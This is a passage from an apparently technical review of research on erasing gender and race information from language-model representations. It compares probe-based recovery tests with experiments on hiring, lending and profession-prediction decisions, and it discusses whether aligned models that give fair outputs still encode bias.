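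Another experiment by Simai and colleagues showed that probes can miss information that is present. The attribute was whether a prompt to the language model Qwen2.5-7B was toxic, and the edit matched the averages and covariances of the toxic and non-toxic groups. New probes recovered toxicity from the edited representations with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 86.8% before the edit. The researchers then reversed the edit exactly and trained probes again, which reached 84.9%. Reversing an edit can't add information, so the edited representations still contained information that the earlier probes had failed to find. Anyone who knows which edit a developer used can do the same if the edit is reversible, which projections are not.

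### Information that nobody uses

The main objection to these experiments is that a model does not necessarily use what a probe can recover. The chest X-ray models' representations clearly revealed sex, but removing it made almost no difference to how well the models detected disease. On this view, a recovery test checks for a harm that may never occur, and a developer who keeps erasing until every probe fails may ruin a model that was treating people fairly. Kumar and colleagues' experiments show that erasure can do this to classifiers that ignored the attribute.

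I find no good reply to the objection where a model is finished and its decision rule is fixed. 

The developer can change the attribute and see whether the decisions change, and a probe adds little to that.

The objection is much weaker for word embeddings and language models, which other people use to build their own models. They may train a classifier on these representations with records of past decisions. If those decisions were biased, training will favor the use of any trace of the attribute that helps reproduce them, whether or not the original model used it. Gonen and Goldberg had this situation in mind, and successfully recovering gender from such a representation is a good reason not to advertise it as gender-neutral.

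Elazar and Goldberg proved that, with their balanced data, a classifier satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds if no predictor can recover the attribute from its representation. However, a recoverable attribute doesn't imply unequal decisions, and no experiment can establish that every predictor would fail. Simai and colleagues, whose eraser has the best results so far, write that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", because an attribute can be entangled with the task and incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

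## Experiments that measure decisions after removal

Recovery tests do not show whether decisions become fairer. To find out, researchers remove the attribute and compare the model's decisions across groups. Some train a new classifier on the edited representations. Others edit a language model while it runs and have it evaluate matched pairs of applicants.

### Classifiers trained on edited representations

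The usual measure on Bias in Bios is the true-positive gap. For surgeons, this is the share of male surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons, minus the same share for female surgeons. Researchers combine the gaps for the 28 professions by taking their root mean square:

gap = √[(gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gap₂₈²) / 28]

Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling and gives large gaps more weight. Two professions with gaps of 0.3 and −0.1 have a combined gap of 0.22.

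Ravfogel and colleagues measured this gap before and after iterative nullspace projection, using three kinds of representation.

| Representation | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.203 | 0.124 | 78.2% | 80.1% |
| Summed word vectors | 0.184 | 0.089 | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| BERT | 0.184 | 0.095 | 80.9% | 75.2% |

The gap fell by between 39% and 52%. The remaining gaps also followed stereotypes less closely. With BERT, the correlation between a profession's gap in favour of women and its share of women fell from 0.883 to 0.470.

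A smaller gap can mean a worse classifier, since one that labels everyone a professor has no gap. Removing random directions helps check for this. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) compares random removal with two erasers, one that uses attribute labels and another, H-SAL, that uses the text of people's profiles. Random removal barely changed the gap for any of five attributes. The gaps related to users' status started at roughly 9–12%, and both erasers narrowed them substantially, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy. Gender gaps were small to begin with, and the one on StackOverflow was only 0.3%, which left almost nothing to remove.

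Success is harder to judge when the task and the attribute are strongly correlated. In another experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted the sentiment of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and varied the share of happy tweets that were in African-American English. The sad tweets had the opposite proportions.

| African-American English among happy tweets | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
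|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.16 | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.24 | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.15 | 84% | 67% |

The last row has the largest reduction in the gap, but also a 17-point loss of accuracy. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because guessing the sentiment from the dialect alone would be right 80% of the time, so a classifier that stops using dialect must lose some correct answers. Saillenfest and Lemberger warn that the true-positive gap may be a bad measure of fairness in such cases, because strong debiasing inevitably harms the main task.

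### Whether internal measures predict biased decisions

Counting decisions requires suitable test data for every application. Measuring bias once inside the model would take much less work, but it assumes that bias in the applications will follow that measurement. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on word embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*.

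Their internal measure was the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT. For each word w, it compares the average similarity to male words a with the average similarity to female words b:

s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b)

WEAT then checks whether s is higher for one set of words, such as career words, than for another, such as family words.

The team made many versions of each embedding, some less biased and some more, either by dropping sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. They used each version in an application and checked whether the application's bias rose and fell with the embedding's WEAT score. The applications included hate-speech detection in English and Spanish, and English coreference resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", a biased system may decide that "she"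 is the nurse.

Across hundreds of models, no correlation held in general. In coreference resolution, WEAT correlated moderately and positively with bias for word2vec embeddings but not for fastText embeddings. In English hate-speech detection, its correlation with the gap in detection rates was positive when the team moved the vectors and negative when they changed the training text. There was no consistent relationship in Spanish. Superficial debiasing is unlikely to explain these results. The team avoided projection methods to prevent it and checked that their own methods changed which words clustered together.

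A mismatch between the words in the two tests explains part of the result. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference resolution but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Even in coreference resolution, the system was still biased at a WEAT score of zero. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false links, differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

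In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) reversed the experiment by making a model's decisions fairer and then examining what had changed inside it. They trained the language model RoBERTa to predict professions from biographies, using the original data or one of three altered versions. Scrubbing deletes first names and gendered words. Subsampling drops biographies until each profession has as many women as men, and oversampling repeats some biographies to get the same balance.

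The researchers measured how easily a probe could learn gender from each model's representations. They measured bias in the models' decisions by the correlation between the gap in women's and men's true-positive rates in each profession and the share of women in that profession. They then retrained only the last layer of each model on the original biographies, keeping the rest frozen, and measured the decisions again.

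| Training data | Ease of extracting gender | Correlation of gap with share of women | Same correlation after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling produced by far the fairest decisions, but most of the bias returned once the last layer was trained on the original data. Orgad and colleagues also trained a last layer on subsampled data while leaving RoBERTa unchanged, and the correlation was then only 0.15. A developer can therefore make decisions fairer without changing the representation.

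In coreference resolution, the ease of extracting gender accounted for 82% of the variation in one measure of biased behaviour, compared with only 25% for an adaptation of WEAT for language models. In profession prediction, ease of extraction accounted for only 5% of the variation in the correlation shown in the table before the classifier was retrained, but 30% afterwards.

These results depend on using the same text for both measurements. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) repeats one of the comparisons but takes the internal measurement on a different dataset, and the relationship disappears (r² = 0.025).

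Newer language models also show a gap between what they associate with a group and how they treat it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. In one set of prompts, each model divided 100 probability points among levels of social status for a surname. In another, it scored matched candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned 62 more points to high status for elite surnames than for common ones, but scored the matched candidates almost identically. In five of the eight models, the effect on scores was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

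Across the eight models, the correlation between association and treatment was 0.201 (p = 0.633). This sample is too small to rule out a real relationship, and the associations were measured from the models' answers rather than their representations. Still, Gemini's decisions were already nearly equal despite its strong association, so a developer who erased that association would have had little bias in its decisions to correct.

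The two sides of this dispute disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. An internal measure can help compare versions of one model on one task, if the researcher takes it on the same text. None of this work supports using a single internal score to certify decisions in other settings.

### Editing race and gender in résumé screening

The best evidence that an internal edit can equalise decisions comes from Karvonen and Marks. They took 111 real IT résumés and changed the names and pronouns to signal the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female). A language model decided whether to interview each candidate. The gap is the difference in interview rates between versions of the same résumés.

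Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about fair hiring. These instructions seemed to work with simple prompts, where all four open-weight models had gaps below 2 points. Karvonen and Marks then made the prompts more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the same instructions, gaps rose to as much as 12 points. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompts included text from Meta.

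The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Meta's careers page mentions people from all backgrounds, so Karvonen and Marks deleted every phrase about diversity from the text, but the gaps stayed about the same size. They also found gaps in the same direction with text from Palantir and a job in Texas.

Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap under the Meta prompt, but it came back when the prompt also demanded the top 10%. Neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the written reasoning, and neither did Karvonen and Marks when they closely examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because skills from a government and military career were transferable, but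 rejected "Todd Baker", with the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

The researchers then applied affine concept editing to the four open-weight models. This method sets each activation's race and gender components to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The method requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could not try it on the commercial models.

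The race and gender directions came from short synthetic scenarios, so applying them to résumés already tested whether the edit transfers to other kinds of text. A harder test used anonymised résumés with an added line about an alumni technology network, either from a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or from a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse, a preference that deleting names would not have prevented. The edit removed most of this preference even though it had not been built from examples about colleges. Colleges also differ in prestige and in other ways, so the preference may not be entirely about race, but a race direction from unrelated texts would probably not have reduced it much if race played no part.

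The edit had drawbacks. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and the share of candidates interviewed under the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interviewed before | Interviewed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
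| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Losses on MMLU ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 points. Karvonen and Marks say that the changes in interview rates come mainly from correcting bias, but this can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. If one group's rate is 12 points higher and the edit moves both groups to a rate in between, the average changes by at most 6 points. The average actually rose by 13.5 points, so the edit also made the model more lenient with everyone. This added leniency isn't unfair, but it would matter to an employer with a fixed number of interviews. Under the simple prompts, the rate changed by at most 1.8 points.

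Names can also still matter when the gap is small. If a model prefers the Black version of ten résumés and the White version of ten others, the gap is zero even though all twenty preferences depended on the name. The experiment can't test equalized odds either, because nobody knows which candidates would have done the job well.

Karvonen and Marks also note that they tested only Black and White candidates and only two genders, that most of their prompts had no detailed job description, and that screening résumés is only one part of hiring.

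All four edited models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published a replication of the edit on newer ones. Meanwhile, the bias has changed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of 14 models, each tested on more than 24,000 paired postings. OpenAI's models favoured White candidates by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no racial gap in 2026. The 2026 result is encouraging but may not hold under other prompts, because the models in the résumé experiment also looked fair until the prompts changed. An edit that pushed decisions a fixed amount towards Black candidates would have helped in 2023 and done harm in 2024. Setting both groups to a midpoint avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which group the model favours.

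### Weak transfer in smaller models

Two months earlier, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) had reported more mixed results with two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. Nguyen and Tan invented university and job applicants whose names suggested one of four races. Telling the models to be fair did not solve the problem, and Gemma's bias score in hiring rose from 8.55 to 20.34 when the prompt told it not to discriminate.

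To find where a model represents race, researchers trained a subspace, which is a set of directions in the model's representations. They copied the part of one applicant's representation that lies in the subspace into another applicant's, and adjusted the subspace to make the model decide as it would have if the applicants' names had been swapped. For Gemma, a subspace with 500 of the representation's 2,048 dimensions worked best. Copying produced the expected decision in up to 85% of tests.

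Nguyen and Tan then tried two edits. Race averaging replaces this part of each representation with the average over applicants of all races, while race projection deletes it. To score bias, they computed the standard deviation of the yes-or-no decisions for the four races for each set of qualifications, then averaged it over all applicants. The score runs from 0 to 50 and, unlike a gap in rates, counts every case in which race changed a decision, whichever group benefited.

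| Gemma 2B | Bias score | Asian accepted | Black accepted | Latino accepted | White accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, no edit | 13.54 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Admissions, averaging | 5.75 | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Admissions, projection | 2.60 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| Hiring, no edit | 8.55 | 63.8% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 69.5% |
| Hiring, averaging | 5.31 | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
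| Hiring, projection | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging cut the bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring. In admissions, it also turned a 12-point lead for White over Black applicants into a 5-point lead for Black applicants. Projection reduced the score further in admissions, but its score in hiring was perfect only because the model rejected every applicant. Deleting 500 random dimensions had the same effect in both tasks, so the model was probably reacting to the damage rather than to the loss of information about race. With LLaMA, averaging reduced the score by 32% in admissions, but no edit worked in hiring.

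Nguyen and Tan also applied the subspace from Gemma's admissions task to new settings. In hiring, averaging lowered the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67 and changed the acceptance rate by only 4 points. However, deleting random dimensions at the same layer lowered the score to 3.95, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with race. When the prompt presented the same information as a bulleted list, averaging cut the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, averaging lowered the score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging the entire representation lowered it almost as much, to 5.05. With LLaMA, none of the transfers were useful.

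Karvonen and Marks knew of these failures and chose synthetic scenarios partly to see whether their own edit would transfer. It did, and several differences could explain why. Their models were larger, and they changed one direction per attribute at every layer, while Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at the last token of a single layer. Karvonen and Marks also derived their directions from 116 scenario templates, so the directions were less likely to pick up the features of one prompt. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which matters.

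### Sparse-autoencoder features and gendered words

In SHIFT, a person switches off features that are irrelevant to a classifier's task. The method was first tested on a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their biographies. On biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, the classifier's accuracy rose from 63% to 93% after SHIFT and some retraining, matching a classifier trained on balanced data.

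A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, argues that this test was too easy. Marks and colleagues had switched off 55 features, ten of them at the start of the network, where the model has looked up a vector for each token but has not yet combined words. The critique measures the effect of switching off these ten separately from that of the other 45, without retraining the classifier afterwards.

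| Features switched off | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| The 10 at the start | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84.0% | 58.5% |

Suppressing the ten early features produced most of the improvement, especially for the group that the classifier handled worst. Because these features respond to individual words, deleting the words should work without the autoencoder. A new classifier trained on biographies without pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group. It used an earlier layer than the original experiment, and accuracy at the original layer was 86.5%.

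One reply to the critique accepts that deleting words can match SHIFT here, and adds that SHIFT may fail wherever deleting words would fail. It also argues that looking through features can reveal a misleading cue that nobody had suspected, whereas someone who deletes words must already know which ones cause the problem. That would be valuable, but this experiment doesn't test it, because everyone already knew that gender was the problem.

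The features in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* are less tied to particular words. Shan and Mueller gave Gemma-2 9B lists of names or professions and told it to write a race, gender or education level beside each. They measured bias with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's share of answers in each category, P(c), with a reference share, R(c):

KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

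For race and gender, the reference gives every group an equal share. The divergence is 0 if the model labels half of all engineers as women, 0.37 if it labels 10% as women, and 0.69 if it labels none as women.

Switching off the features with the largest estimated effect on answers about names cut race bias in professions by 34.2% and gender bias by 6.1%. Selecting features the same way for education increased education bias by 75.5%. Without those features, the model defaulted to "Bachelor's degree" for many professions, including in every answer for teachers. Switching off the features most correlated with each education level cut education bias by 30.7% and gender bias by 4%, but increased race bias by 3%.

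Shan and Mueller found that averaging over professions hid opposite effects. Removing the race features lowered the divergence by 1.27 for engineers and 1.45 for sheriffs, but raised it by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters. For race, removing only the features that both selection methods had chosen could increase the bias by more than 95%.

These are labels for professions, not decisions about people. For education, bias is measured against the actual distribution among US workers, so it is closer to factual error than to discrimination. The results are better evidence that feature selection can go wrong than that any of these edits would make hiring fairer.

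### Neuron pruning and opposing effects

Pruning neurons gave even less predictable results. Martra and colleagues tested their pruned models on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions give enough information to answer correctly. Others give too little, and the bias score measures how far the model then falls back on stereotypes. Positive scores indicate stereotyped answers, and negative scores indicate the opposite. The table shows the results for religion in two Llama models after pruning the neurons that reacted most to a change of religion.

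| Model | Neurons pruned | Bias, too little information | Bias, enough information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Pruning five neurons in the smaller model improved one score and worsened the other, and pruning 40 worsened both. In the larger model, pruning five neurons slightly increased the bias. Pruning 20 nearly eliminated it on one kind of question and reversed it on the other, so a developer who tested only that setting might have reported a success.

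The models' text was just as inconsistent. In one continuation, the smaller model originally had a police officer threaten to shoot a Black man. After Martra and colleagues pruned five race-sensitive neurons, the officer instead said he would have to search the man. But the pruned model also continued a sentence about a Latino family by saying that the neighbours started to hate them, which the original model had not done.

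Removing the neurons barely affected general ability, and the smaller model kept 99.49% of its average performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. The neurons influenced how the models treated groups, but Martra and colleagues had selected them by the strength of their reaction, not the direction.

Suppose one neuron pushes the answer 3 units towards a stereotype and another pushes it 2 units away, so the net bias is 1. Pruning the second neuron raises the bias to 3. Pruning the first reverses it to −2, and only pruning both removes it. Martra and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which Voria and colleagues selected and pruned neurons that pushed towards the stereotyped answer. This consistently made the model less confident in stereotyped answers.

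### What separates the successes from the failures

The successful edits did not have to defeat every probe. Iterative nullspace projection leaves nonlinear traces of gender, yet it roughly halved the gaps in profession prediction. The affine edit is not guaranteed to defeat even linear probes, but it closed most of the gaps in résumé screening. Success depended more on whether the edit changed the information driving the decisions, and on what else it changed.

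The outcome depends partly on the value that replaces the removed information. In the hiring task, deleting the race subspace made Gemma 2B reject everyone, while setting race to an average kept the model working. In the admissions task, however, deleting race worked better than averaging it. Karvonen and Marks found in early trials that setting the race and gender components to zero worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but severely damaged the Gemma-3 models, so they used midpoints. An unnatural value can push a model into giving everyone the same answer, which counts as perfect on any measure of equality, so a gap between groups is hard to interpret without the acceptance rate.

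Suppression also worked better when the features were chosen in a setting similar to the one where the model made its decisions. A subspace learned from applications written as prose failed on the same applications written as a list, and a method of choosing features that worked for race made education bias worse. The résumé experiment is the main exception, and a strong one, because its directions carried over from synthetic scenarios to real résumés and from names to colleges. Until someone repeats it with newer models and more groups, developers have good reason to test an edit on the exact prompts the deployed system will use.

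Later training can bring back bias that an earlier intervention removed. In Orgad and colleagues' subsampled model, gender was still easy to extract, and a final layer trained on the original data used it again. When Ravfogel and colleagues retrained their final layer, however, they kept the projection in place, so the new layer never received the deleted directions.

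## Studies of models whose outputs already look fair

In the experiments described so far, developers chose something inside a model and removed it. With large language models, companies more often rely on training. They first train a model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, a stage researchers call alignment. Developers reward the model for better answers during this stage and don't have to identify or delete a learned feature.

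An aligned model that treats two groups equally may have lost the association that would cause bias, or training may only have stopped that association from affecting its answers to familiar kinds of questions. In the second case, a new kind of prompt or a little more training could bring the bias back.

A model can give equal outputs for two inputs whether or not it registers the detail that differs between them, so researchers also examine the model's activations. They first check that the decisions are equal for matched pairs of inputs, then compare the activations within each pair. A difference in activations shows only that the model registers the changed detail. To find out whether that difference can affect decisions, researchers amplify or reverse it and see whether the decisions change.

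### Equal approvals for matched mortgage applications

Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma-3 12B, an aligned model, on mortgage applications in a preliminary draft titled *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They created 1,500 pairs of applications and had the model approve or deny each one. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name.

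The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name, a split well within chance (p = 0.83). The nearly equal rates therefore didn't come from many opposite preferences cancelling out. The model's margin between approving and denying didn't differ reliably between White and Black names either.

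Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the model's activations for the White name from those for the Black name at the last token, where the model makes its decision, and averaged this difference over all pairs. The length of the average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal while learning to ignore it, and then suppresses it at the end.

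Between layers 24 and 46 of the 48, the difference grew roughly in proportion to the representations, and was about 1% of their size at both layers. Language models commonly rescale their activations just before the output, which might explain part of the final drop.

### What a fortyfold edit can show

The next step was to add the average difference μ to the activations h of individual applications, multiplied by a strength α:

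h′ = h + αμ

Tripathy and Buckmann applied edits at strengths from 5 to 40. In layers 18 to 24, the highest strength turned nearly all 32 approvals for applications with White names into denials. The opposite edit had much less effect on applications with Black names, and neither edit turned many denials into approvals.

These edits changed the activations far more than a name does. Replacing a White name with a Black one moves the activations by about one μ on average, and the matched pairs had already shown that this almost never changes the decision. Since μ is about 1% of the size of the representation at layer 24, a strength of 40 adds a vector about 40% as long as the representation. The experiment shows that the signal can change decisions when greatly amplified, but not that it affects them in ordinary use.

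The same problem affects a further test of the late layers, where edits had little effect. When the researchers added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, a strength of 10 was enough to reverse all 32 approvals. They conclude that the late difference is a real signal and not accumulated noise. But the layer 46 difference is much longer than layer 24's own, so the same strength makes a larger change.

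A better test of ordinary use would remove the difference at its natural size, one layer at a time. If one part of the model penalised Black names and a later part compensated, blocking the compensation would produce a gap in approvals.

As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of White names and with pairs of Black names. The average differences were much smaller, and adding them reversed far fewer approvals, so not every change of name produces the original result. However, multiplying a smaller difference by the same strength also makes the edit weaker. Subtracting μ is a better control for this, because it is as strong an edit as adding μ but rarely reversed approvals for applicants with Black names. The placebos also can't fully separate race from other things that typically Black and White names may suggest, such as social class.

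In Gemma, the one-sided effect looks like a latent prejudice, since moving an application towards the Black average led to denials. But in Qwen2.5 14B the asymmetry was reversed, and edits mostly changed decisions for applicants with Black names. Editing Llama 3.1 8B produced no reliable reversals. At the layers where the edits had any effect, the model put less than half of its probability on the two permitted answers, so it had probably stopped working properly. All three models approved both groups equally and had a growing internal difference, but the effect of editing on decisions varied between them.

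Tripathy and Buckmann also searched for the signal with sparse autoencoders at four layers of Gemma. They ranked the features by how much their activity differed by race, after allowing for the financial details, but the top features had no recognisable connection to race. The signal may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small. A reviewer using a method like SHIFT would have found no race feature to switch off.

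In another experiment, training only 5,888 of Gemma's 12 billion parameters made it discriminate. This is weak evidence of a hidden bias, because the training directly rewarded denying applicants with Black names. A model that can tell the names apart could learn that rule without any prior tendency to follow it.

The draft also can't show that alignment suppressed an earlier bias. The version of Gemma without alignment approved every application, whatever the credit risk, so there were no biased decisions to compare with. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that they don't know which of the effects come from alignment.

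### Associations that come closer to bias

An internal difference between Black and White names isn't a bias in itself, but a difference in how the model rates people's ability would be more worrying. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for one in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* They defined a competence direction as the model's average activations on sentences by self-described experts minus its average activations on sentences by beginners. A person's competence score is how far the activations point along this direction.

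Hiring rates for Karvonen and Marks's 111 IT résumés didn't differ significantly between groups, but the competence scores did. Adding the competence direction raised Gemma-2 2B's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%.

This is closer to what people usually mean by a hidden bias, though the score is an imperfect measure. In Llama 3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher than accepted ones, so that model evidently based its decisions on something other than what the score measures. The differences also didn't follow one stereotype. For example, Gemma-2 9B gave high competence scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users when they asked work-related questions and mentioned their background.

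A before-and-after comparison is more informative about what training does. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, gave three small models neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and let them continue. They scored each profession's expressed bias as

(female continuations − male continuations) / all continuations

On the same openings, the researchers also measured how far the models' activations pointed along a gender direction. They then trained the models on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias and repeated both measurements.

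The expressed bias fell, but the professions still differed along the gender direction. The improvement also didn't always hold on realistic tasks such as writing stories. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that projecting out the gender direction affected the gendered continuations, so the models were at least partly using that direction.

Telling the trained models to describe people in the way that was usual in the 1950s also brought the stereotypes back. This result is harder to interpret, because following such an instruction requires information about old gender roles, and a historian can describe those roles accurately without endorsing them. The stereotypes in the stories are more troubling because nobody had asked for them.

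### Biased answers to indirect questions

Researchers can't inspect the internals of most commercial models, but they can test them with less obvious questions. Bai, Wang and colleagues tested eight aligned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025). GPT-4 showed little bias on standard measures. For example, when a question about two people gave too little information to answer, it correctly said so 98% of the time.

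Their word-association test gives the model a list of words and tells it to write one of two group labels beside each. Suppose the labels are Julia and Ben, and the list has seven words about weddings and seven about offices. The bias score is

(share of Julia's words about weddings) + (share of Ben's words about offices) − 1

If Julia gets five wedding words and two office words, and Ben gets two wedding words and five office words, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A perfect split along stereotyped lines scores 1, and an even mixture scores 0. In one trial, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones. Across the models, Bai and colleagues found stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

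In a second test, GPT-4 had to assign two roles to two people. It tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretarial job and the White candidate for an executive one. Its decisions were less biased than its word associations, and less biased still when each question covered only one person. In that format, it answered yes for women studying science 91% of the time and for women studying humanities every time. A forced choice can reveal a weak preference that would rarely affect separate decisions about each applicant, so these results matter most for systems that rank people or divide tasks between them.

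A one-point rise in the word-association score went with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. However, GPT-4 did the word-association and decision tasks in the same prompt for this comparison, so its first answer may have influenced the second.

The models date from 2024 or earlier. Many newer ones reason before they answer, which reduces implicit bias in some cases, according to *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, still found many stereotypes in seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models were more likely to describe privileged groups favorably than to describe disadvantaged ones unfavorably. In fill-in-the-blank questions about race, they refused 13.6% of prompts with negative descriptions and 3.4% of those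 with positive ones.

The title's claim that training redirected the bias is less well supported. When the models answered direct questions about who should get a job or resource, they chose the stereotyped option 98% of the time, compared with 81.5% when completing sentences. If they had learned to avoid stereotypes only when a question was obviously about bias, their answers to direct questions should have been less stereotyped. They did refuse the direct questions more often (16.1% against 9.7%). Kumar and colleagues examined only outputs, so they can't say what training left inside the models.

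### Less awareness of race, more biased associations

Alignment may sometimes strengthen an association by making the model less likely to detect that race is involved. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. It used explicit prompts to ask whether the model agreed that "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, and implicit prompts to instruct the model to pair "black" and "white" with such words.

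| Share of answers linking "black" with the negative side | Before alignment | After alignment | Unbiased result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit prompts | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's figure on the implicit prompts fell to 38.5%, a slight lean the other way. They suspected that the model had been processing the two words as colours, and that its safety training therefore had no effect.

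To check this, they took the activations for the two words from the implicit prompts and inserted them into a question about whether a masked word referred to race or colour. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the aligned version's activations favoured "colour", while the unaligned version's were close to neutral. They then replaced the aligned model's activations with ones from a phrase clearly about race, which reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced the figure to 42.4%, below the neutral 50%.

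The model became less biased when researchers made race more prominent, which reverses the usual logic of removal. The case is also rather special, because if a model really takes "black" to be a colour, pairing it with "tragic" may reflect the language of mourning more than a view about Black people. Sun and colleagues count any association that a reader could plausibly take as racial, which is reasonable for judging harm to readers but doesn't predict how the model would treat an applicant. The smaller model whose internals they examined also gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, so it didn't look fair to begin with.

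### Alignment that makes demographic effects larger

Alignment doesn't always make outputs look fair. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of US employment. The profiles stated each candidate's qualifications and demographic group. On average, the aligned models selected women 13% more often than equally qualified men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones.

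Ten of the models came in both an aligned and an unaligned version. The changes that Wang and colleagues report for these pairs imply roughly the following differences in selection rates:

| | Before alignment | After alignment | Increase in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +3% | +13% | 396% |
| Black candidates, compared with White | +2% | +10% | 413% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with others | −3% | −8% | 152% |

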